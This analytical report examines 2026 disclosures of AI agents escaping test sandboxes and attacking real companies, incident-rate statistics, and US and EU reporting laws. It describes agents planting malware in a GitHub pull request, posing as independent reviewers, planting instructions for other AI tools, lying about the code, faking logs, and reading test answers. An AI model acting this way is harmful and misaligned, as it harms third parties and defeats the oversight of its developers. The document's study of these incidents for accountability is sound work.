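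Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But on 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes. Google had known since July. It had decided against public disclosure because, it said, Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. So there probably were other affected clients when The Record asked about them in August. Later in the same post, Irregular more accurately refers to the disclosure processes of only "some of the relevant parties".

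Adding up the companies' disclosures probably counts at least one victim more than once. Irregular wrote that models from a few of its clients were involved in the incident with the duplicated name, and that different models had targeted the same domain. Anthropic's victim may therefore be the same organisation as OpenAI's. While the names remain secret, only Irregular or its clients can confirm whether it is.

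### The AI Security Institute's open-source case

AISI detected its incident while the test was still running. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then checked all 122 runs of the same evaluation with automated scans and manual review, and found unsanctioned actions going back to 25 July.

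In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. It searched GitHub for words related to the task and found a public project that it seems to have mistakenly connected with the test. It then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that hid malware in what looked like a bug fix. To get the change approved, it used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented identities. It also left instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find and follow.

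A member of the public became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious part with a new version while claiming to have fixed a mistake. It used its second account to back up the denial, and its reasoning shows that it planned to delay that comment to make it look independent. A maintainer refused to approve the change.

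People on GitHub had therefore recognised the attack from public evidence alone. They could see the proposed code, the comments and the two accounts supporting each other, but not the emails to the maintainers, the Tor traffic or the agent's reasoning. Nothing in the public material obviously pointed to AISI. The bystander's warning protected the project, but AISI learned of the attack through its own network alert.

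The public evidence was also fragile. The agent edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. After the incident, AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. The cleanup was sensible because the planted instructions could have misled other AI tools. But anyone checking AISI's account must now rely on copies made before the removal or on the extracts in AISI's technical report, which replaces names of people and accounts with labels.

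AISI acknowledges that some of the agent's actions had limited effects. For instance, when the suspicious user ran the malware, the agent briefly gained access to that user's isolated environment. If the user had been less careful, the agent might have accessed a personal computer.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of a developer's search

On 6 August, Frontier Security, a US startup, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had accessed the internet while the startup was testing the model's defensive skills. The Next Web (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that left the sandbox's internet connection open. The model found the connection, copied the test's files from GitHub and read the answers. According to Forkast, it did not try to attack any outside system.

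Frontier acknowledged the leak in its sandbox, but argued that Kimi K3's use of it pointed to weak internal restraints. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the resulting dispute over how much blame belonged to the model and how much to the configuration. Using the leak was certainly cheating, but whether it was a security incident depends on the definition. It would have counted in a search for any unexpected internet access, but not in a search for break-ins.

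Frontier ran the test reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, though the headline could suggest that Moonshot did. Frontier used a sandbox built on AISI's open-source testing software. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, Moonshot has no transcripts of such outside runs, so even a thorough search of its own records would miss them.

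### Rates and missing denominators

The disclosures differ enormously in how much they tell the public about the search behind each count.

| Disclosure | Runs searched | Incidents found | Time unnoticed | Who was told | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | 141,006 | 3, in 6 runs | About 3 months for the earliest | Irregular, PyPI and the victims, one of which had not yet responded | Victims' names; most transcripts |
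| Anthropic, later assessment | About 481 million transcripts | 4, in 7 runs | About 7 months for the January case | All affected parties | Victims' names; details of the January case |
| OpenAI on Irregular's test, 4 August | Not given | 1 | Not given | Affected third parties | Website, model and date |
| AISI, 4 August | 122 | 19 actions, in 10 runs | Up to 3 days | GitHub, the users contacted, other affected parties and OpenAI | Names of the project and the people |
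| Meta, 5 August | Not given | 1 | Not given | Not given | Victim, date and extent of any changes |
| Frontier Security on Kimi K3, 6 August | Not given | 1, with no outside victim | Not given | The public | Number of comparable runs |

AISI's numbers are the easiest to turn into a rate because they come from one evaluation with a known number of runs. The rate is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and comparable, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. That interval accounts for chance variation across 122 runs, but not for the several problems with the test's design.

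AISI compared two simulated networks and tested seven models, so the runs were not repetitions of one experiment. Two of the models took all the unsanctioned actions. The following breakdown is inferred from the published numbers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
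| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 25 would have been bad at that model's observed rate, rather than ten.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's run also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had not made misbehaviour easier, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

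Conditions also varied between runs. In some, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve unless the agent went beyond its limits. After the alert, AISI stopped every agent that was still working, so those agents had less time to misbehave than the others.

Even a perfect estimate for this test would provide little information about ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to attack a network, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and given them open internet access without telling them how they could use it. A customer who asks a model to fix a website creates almost none of these conditions. Anthropic's tests indicated that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

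A model's rate of harmful behaviour can differ greatly between tests. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic based on its own incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, about four times its rate in AISI's test. The exercise used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns against reading the percentage as a real-world frequency.

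Outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate without the number of runs. OpenAI disclosed one break-in from Irregular's tests. If Irregular had searched 100 comparable runs, the rate would be 1%, which would suggest that the model regularly attacks third parties when it gets the chance. If it had searched 100,000, the rate would be 0.001%, which would suggest a very rare accident. OpenAI's statement of 28 July that models had accessed "a few accounts" in other evaluations also lacks the number of runs.

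Irregular, by contrast, published a rate without a total. A rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 could mean a handful of incidents across 50,000 simulations, or dozens across a million. Irregular also did not define an "advanced simulation". Simulations without internet access could not have produced an incident, so if most were of that kind, including them makes the rate look lower.

A published denominator can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of a single test, and Anthropic did not say in its July post how often it ran that test. If it ran the test 400 times, for example, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in 1% of those runs. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent had an open connection and a plausible reason to use it.

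Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks and whether it discloses what it finds. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched again. Google had known about three such incidents since July but had none on its public record until September. A ranking of developers by fewest disclosed incidents would have put Google ahead of Anthropic all summer, mostly because Google had not disclosed its own.

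A company that reports finding no incidents should also publish how many runs it searched. If it searched 1,000 comparable runs thoroughly and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If it searched only 20, the rate could be above 10%.

### Was it all misconfiguration?

In the Irregular cases, and in Kimi K3's, the agents got online through access that somebody had left open. After the disclosures of early August, it was easy to conclude that the agents had done no more than use that access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) observed that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all pointed to a misconfiguration at Irregular.

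It does not fit AISI's case, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Some of its task instructions contained mistakes, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

It fits the Hugging Face intrusion even less well, since those agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory that the software's own maker did not know about. Checking the settings before the test could have found Irregular's open connection, but it would not have found that flaw. A sandbox that a single flaw in a package store can open is arguably badly designed, but that is a different problem with a different remedy.

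Even in the Irregular cases, the misconfiguration explains only how the agents reached real systems. Irregular says most runs stayed inside the simulation. Of the models that broke in, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while Gemini and Anthropic's internal research model stopped.

The research model's restraint may have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model continued the attack in most replays. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the researchers inserted a message stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

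## What the law requires to be reported

No AI law forced OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to tell the public about their incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report the most serious AI incidents to the state. But a state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

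AI laws require the model's developer to report incidents, while older laws on cybersecurity and personal data mainly require the victim or whoever runs the affected service to report them. The older laws include the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its cybersecurity directive (NIS2). In the US, they include CIRCIA, a 2022 act on attacks against critical infrastructure, and the rules for Form 8-K, a notice that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One intrusion can fall under several of these laws, and the reports then go to different authorities.

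| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
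| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | Not automatically | $1 million, more for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Not automatically | Similar to California's |
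| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Not automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | Organisation that decides how personal data is used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Affected people, if the risk is high | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
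| NIS2 | Essential and important services, including cloud providers | "Significant incident" | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a further month for a final report | National cybersecurity authority or response team | If the authority decides so | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for essential services |
| CIRCIA | Operators in critical sectors | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | Subpoena, then court action |
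| SEC Form 8-K | Companies listed in the US | Incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company finds it material | SEC | Yes | Depends on the case |

Only Form 8-K routinely makes the company's own report public.

### Which duties are in force

SB 53 is the only one of the three state AI laws already in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison by METR (2026). Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe.

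New York originally chose a much wider trigger. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the first version of its law covered any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and any unauthorised use of a frontier model, provided that the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This clause would have mattered most in July, because the sandbox failure at OpenAI would have fitted its description fairly well. But the legislature repealed it through the amending bill for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The final version is more consistent with California's law and adopts some of its key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

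In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. OpenAI therefore had this duty during the July intrusion, when the Office could not yet fine anyone for neglecting it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

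The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone this duty, but it did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

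No one has to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a detailed rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

### California's definition

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if this results in death or bodily injury. The second kind is a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

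The agents' behaviour matched two of the dangers listed in the law, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and the models evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and nobody has publicly reported damage near $1 billion.

The remaining kind requires no harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that each was uncertain.

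On deception, they noted that public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Better evidence came in late August. Mission Local's summary of the METR and Redwood investigation describes agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much easier to argue, although a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's monitoring.

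The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. A developer that deliberately tests for deception and finds some in the sandbox has nothing to report, which is sensible. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking skills, not whether models will deceive their developer or attack another company, so the exception does not cover it. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

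Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the limited damage at Hugging Face fell far short of 50 deaths. A reasonable counterargument is that the condition depends on the risk the deception demonstrates, so the modest damage does not settle the question. Agents that find an unknown flaw, cooperate across separate test runs and break into a real company have shown a good deal about what they could do to a hospital or a bank. But nearly every improvement in a model's hacking skills increases that risk somewhat, and the law does not define what counts as "materially" increasing it.

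The state's conclusion is therefore defensible but less certain than it sounded. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, stated it at a hearing on 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI published the history of missed warnings. The office later told Mission Local, correctly, that the legislature had not meant the state to hear about "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company, but this incident was unusual.

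A mandatory report would have contained little anyway, probably less than OpenAI's first blog post. The state's form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

### Whether a research model counts

Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, but this doesn't affect the duty to report under SB 53. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including the training of any earlier model it was built on. A report must also include whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which makes sense only if incidents with unreleased models count.

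SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about such models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries might reveal a dangerous research model before it causes an incident. But a developer that does few assessments has little to summarise, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward companies for looking less carefully.

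European law has almost the opposite effect. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so it probably doesn't cover the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to exclude because OpenAI was already selling it. A European duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion may therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered only about 5% of the agents.

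If GPT-5.6 Sol brings the incident within the Act, the incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The intrusion does not obviously fit any of these, although access to personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights.

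The Code of Practice is more specific, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, so there was a breach whether the term means the developer's systems or someone else's. The Code fits this incident better than the other AI rules do, if the model is in scope.

European reports are also much more useful to an investigator because they must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective measures. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

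### What victims must report

Hugging Face had stronger reasons than OpenAI to think it had to report. Under the GDPR, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if nobody copies or misuses the data. The agents read records of search queries, which are personal data if Hugging Face can link them to users. The agents also opened customers' datasets. If Hugging Face was only storing personal data on a customer's behalf, it had to tell the customer, who might then have had to tell the authority.

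A company does not have to report a breach to the authority if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. If Hugging Face knew of a reportable breach by 13 July, when the intrusion ended, its 72 hours to report ended on 16 July, the day it told the public. These reports are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot conclude that a company failed to file one because the authority has announced nothing.

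NIS2's reporting trigger fits the facts best because it includes potential disruption. An incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption" to the service. The access the agents had gained may well have made them capable of causing such disruption. The directive covers Hugging Face only if the company counts as a cloud provider or another listed service under national law. If it does, and the company knew of the incident on 13 July, it had to give a first warning by 14 July.

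Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had listed shares in July, so Form 8-K did not apply. Meta and Google have listed shares, but the SEC's rule concerns incidents that endanger a company's own systems and information. If a model damages someone else's database, its developer may have nothing to report under the rule unless the developer's own systems are also at risk.

A more general weakness of breach laws in these cases is that they put the duty to report on victims. Legislators wrote them for attackers who were criminals or spies and would never file a report. When the attacker is a developer's own agent, the developer has the best evidence but often no duty under these laws to disclose it. The victim may not know that anything happened, as with the two companies that learned of Claude's intrusions from Anthropic.

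### When the clock starts

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, but its staff had known for weeks that agents were getting past controls. The reporting deadline depends heavily on which date it is counted from. The table applies the three main deadlines to four possible start dates, although New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | 72 hours end (New York) | 5 days end (EU Code, cyber breach) | 15 days end (California) |
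|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching other machines | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Someone had taken over the package store | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | The agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines run from 20 July, OpenAI's public announcement the next day came before all of them, although a blog post is not a legal filing. If they run from 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on the second day of that intrusion.

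The earlier dates matter only if the failure of OpenAI's own controls was reportable in its own right. That failure was the incident on 27 June, if there was one, and nobody could have reported the Hugging Face intrusion on 30 June because it had not happened yet. Whether the control failure was reportable depends on the arguments about deception and catastrophic risk discussed above.

The laws also count their reporting deadlines from different events. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could gain time by delaying its determination. Under the GDPR, the period starts when the organisation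 becomes aware of the breach. European data protection authorities interpret awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts, since OpenAI's responders knew about the message board before its leaders did. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. If regulators did otherwise, a company with poor internal communication would get more time to report than a well-run one.

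Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that it could have responded earlier. That admission concerns good security practice and doesn't establish whether OpenAI knew enough to have a legal duty. The outside investigators didn't settle this question either, because they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated and responded.

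### What authorities have done

KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. That does not show that OpenAI filed a report under any of these laws. The clearest official confirmation of a report still comes from the European Commission and concerns a different case, the takeover of the German wiki.

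California's emergency office considered the incident not reportable, but the state still investigated. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR, 2026).

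California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Neither claim depends on the narrow definition in SB 53. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the intrusion, so the court may have to examine what staff knew in June.

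The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No reporting law had made this number public. It is only an allegation, and without a definition of losing control, it is hard to compare with Anthropic's four incidents or AISI's 19 actions. But it is far higher than OpenAI's individual disclosures suggest.

According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, had notified the affected organisations and was engaging constructively with the attorney general. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major lab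 has found.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as restitution and a court order. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a violation. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

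Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers. It also said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the model had escaped from an internal test. The error matters because some legal duties begin only when a company releases a model.

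Pressure for a federal inquiry has come mainly from Congress. Members demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported, and Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta similar questions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and could expect an indictment or sanctions. But that act mainly punishes people who gain access intentionally, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. The US also has no general federal AI law that would let an agency demand an incident report.

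So far, most official activity has come after public disclosure. This does not prove that confidential reporting has failed, since a successful confidential report would leave no public trace. But the public cannot tell whether companies are complying, and neither can the legislator in charge of oversight. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

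### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its proposal would have the law cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

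It might not cover the earlier warnings in May and June, when the agents were bypassing OpenAI's own controls, because a developer could argue that no third party's security was at stake. OpenAI also wants developers to strengthen their internal security, but a duty to do so would not by itself require them to report security failures.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base the trigger on what a government could learn, including unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures. This would catch early warnings, but it would also generate many more reports, and companies would need clearer rules about what counts as unexpected. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting regulators refine the definition over time and letting a company in an emergency send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want authorities to have investigative powers, because officials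 often do not know what to ask until they see the first report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is more favourable to SB 53 and calls it a critical first step. But it also concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Should the reports be confidential?

Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The simplest reason is that an early report may reveal a flaw that other companies have not fixed or passwords that still work, and publishing it could help another attacker. The legislature gave this reason in the law, writing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

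Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to be candid. A company that expects its first account of an incident to appear in a lawsuit will have its lawyers remove anything uncertain. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. OpenAI published more than most of its competitors and California sued it, which will not encourage others to come forward. CIRCIA addresses this problem by limiting the use of reports in lawsuits and regulatory action.

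In the Hugging Face case, an authority with confidential reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI could also have matched their evidence without publishing sensitive clues, such as the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Under current law, though, Hugging Face's report would probably have gone to a data protection or cybersecurity authority, and OpenAI's to California's emergency office or the European AI Office. Those authorities could match the evidence only if they shared the reports they received.

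The main objection is that nobody outside the company can check the reports. Officials have no transcripts to compare with the company's summary, and the victims, journalists and researchers who might spot an error never see the summary. As Arnold and Llerena point out, much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion came from people outside government, including employees of competing labs, who worked from public facts.

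Secrecy also hides the emergency office's mistakes. If the office ignored an alarming report or wrongly decided that an incident was not reportable, the public would have no easy way to find out. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but it can include only anonymous, combined information. With so few developers of this size, a detailed summary could easily reveal who was involved, so the office has a strong reason to keep it vague.

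Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents under SB 53, which gives victims and researchers a way to challenge a developer's account. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended this combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. But the emergency office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so a victim's report could go unread even if the evidence is good.

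Security is a convincing reason to keep passwords, victims' names and unfixed flaws confidential, but a much weaker reason to conceal that an incident occurred. Once the immediate danger has passed, California could publish the date, the developer, the type of incident and whether the victim knows about it, while keeping the full report confidential. SB 53 already has a suitable rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may redact sensitive passages, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Extending that rule to incident reports would let outsiders see that evidence exists and how much of it has been withheld.

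## What companies publish when they are not forced to

The reports that companies must file by law are mostly confidential, so nearly everything the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from what companies chose to publish, sometimes only after a journalist had found out. Companies publish through several channels, some of which give outsiders much more to check than others.

### Notices, posts and reports

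A victim's notice is mainly a warning to its users. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which let each user check a small part of what the company reported. Anyone with an older copy of a public model could also compare the files to partly test the company's statement that it had found no tampering with public models, but users could not test what it wrote about internal datasets.

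Hugging Face's longer timeline of 27 July was more useful to other defenders. Elastic, a security software company, matched the stages of the attack to detection rules in its products. This suggests that the techniques were familiar and that others can watch for them, but it is not independent evidence that the agents used them at Hugging Face.

A developer's first post can leave out a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's first post, AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The technical report, which was 37 pages long according to Fortune (2026), came out 36 days after the first post.

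The technical report has a table of events timed to the minute, which anyone can compare with Hugging Face's timeline. Other labs could also test some of its claims. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were never solved by any model in its internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another developer with access to ExploitGym could see whether its own models fail at the same tasks, but only OpenAI can count the messages.

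OpenAI's claims about its usual safeguards are harder to check. In preliminary experiments, the company found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI did not report how many runs it compared. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the research model because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

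Developers publish system cards whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the cards can include incidents too small for a separate post. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and none from other developers' cards. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. METR warns that public descriptions of incidents are often very short, which makes them hard to grade or interpret. Without a transcript, a reader has to trust the developer's account of what the agent was trying to do.

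Threat-intelligence reports describe people who misuse a developer's models, such as criminals and state-backed groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, and a later edition lists two by Anthropic from 2025. Developers have a good reason to publish these reports, which show them catching misuse by other people. The test incidents of summer 2026 would not have fitted in such reports, since no customer was misusing a model.

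Other companies can follow up a threat report by searching their own logs if it includes indicators of compromise. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign drew criticism for leaving them out. Anthropic also publishes totals, such as the number of accounts it has banned, but these do not show whether it caught the most serious cases.

Private notices let the recipient compare the developer's account with its own logs, but outsiders never see the result, and the notice may not reach everyone affected. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of services directly, but the owner of a service is usually not the person whose account the agents used. On 26 May, for example, agents found six leaked Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository. If OpenAI told only Hugging Face, the tokens' owners would depend on Hugging Face to tell them.

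### Telling the software's maker first

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes details only after customers can install a fix. The maker usually gets a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory on 6 July and later reported others. It also helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. On 27 July, JFrog announced in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had released a fix, and it told customers running their own copies to update.

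Several CVE records appeared the same day. One of them, *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and lists the affected versions. Its one-sentence description says the weakness could let an attacker gain extra privileges "under specific conditions". The record gives customers enough information to decide whether to update and reveals little to attackers.

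Like JFrog's release notes, these records do not link the flaws to the incident. At least three of the records credit OpenAI researchers with reporting the flaw, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, but at that point neither company had confirmed that the agents had exploited those flaws. OpenAI's August report partly filled the gap by giving the CVE number of one flaw that agents had used to tamper with Artifactory's stored files.

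JFrog's account is also flattering to both companies. JFrog wrote that OpenAI had reported the flaws "immediately" and was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but it gave no date for either the report or the event. JFrog was probably counting from 5 July, when OpenAI noticed that Artifactory had been taken over, although agents had been exploiting it since May. The agents were back online on 8 July through a separate flaw that neither company knew about, so "fully patched" meant only that OpenAI had dealt with the known flaws.

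### Modal and "Organization 1"

Hugging Face initially wrote only that the agents had used an environment on "a third-party provider's infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI did not name the provider in July either, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters it was Modal, according to Quartz (2026). Modal wrote in a public note that it is named in Hugging Face's timeline, so Hugging Face may have added the name later.

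Modal described the customer's open application and said the agents' code had stayed inside that customer's container and had not affected other customers. It published no logs to support this, but its customers could compare their own settings with the ones it described, and journalists knew whom to question.

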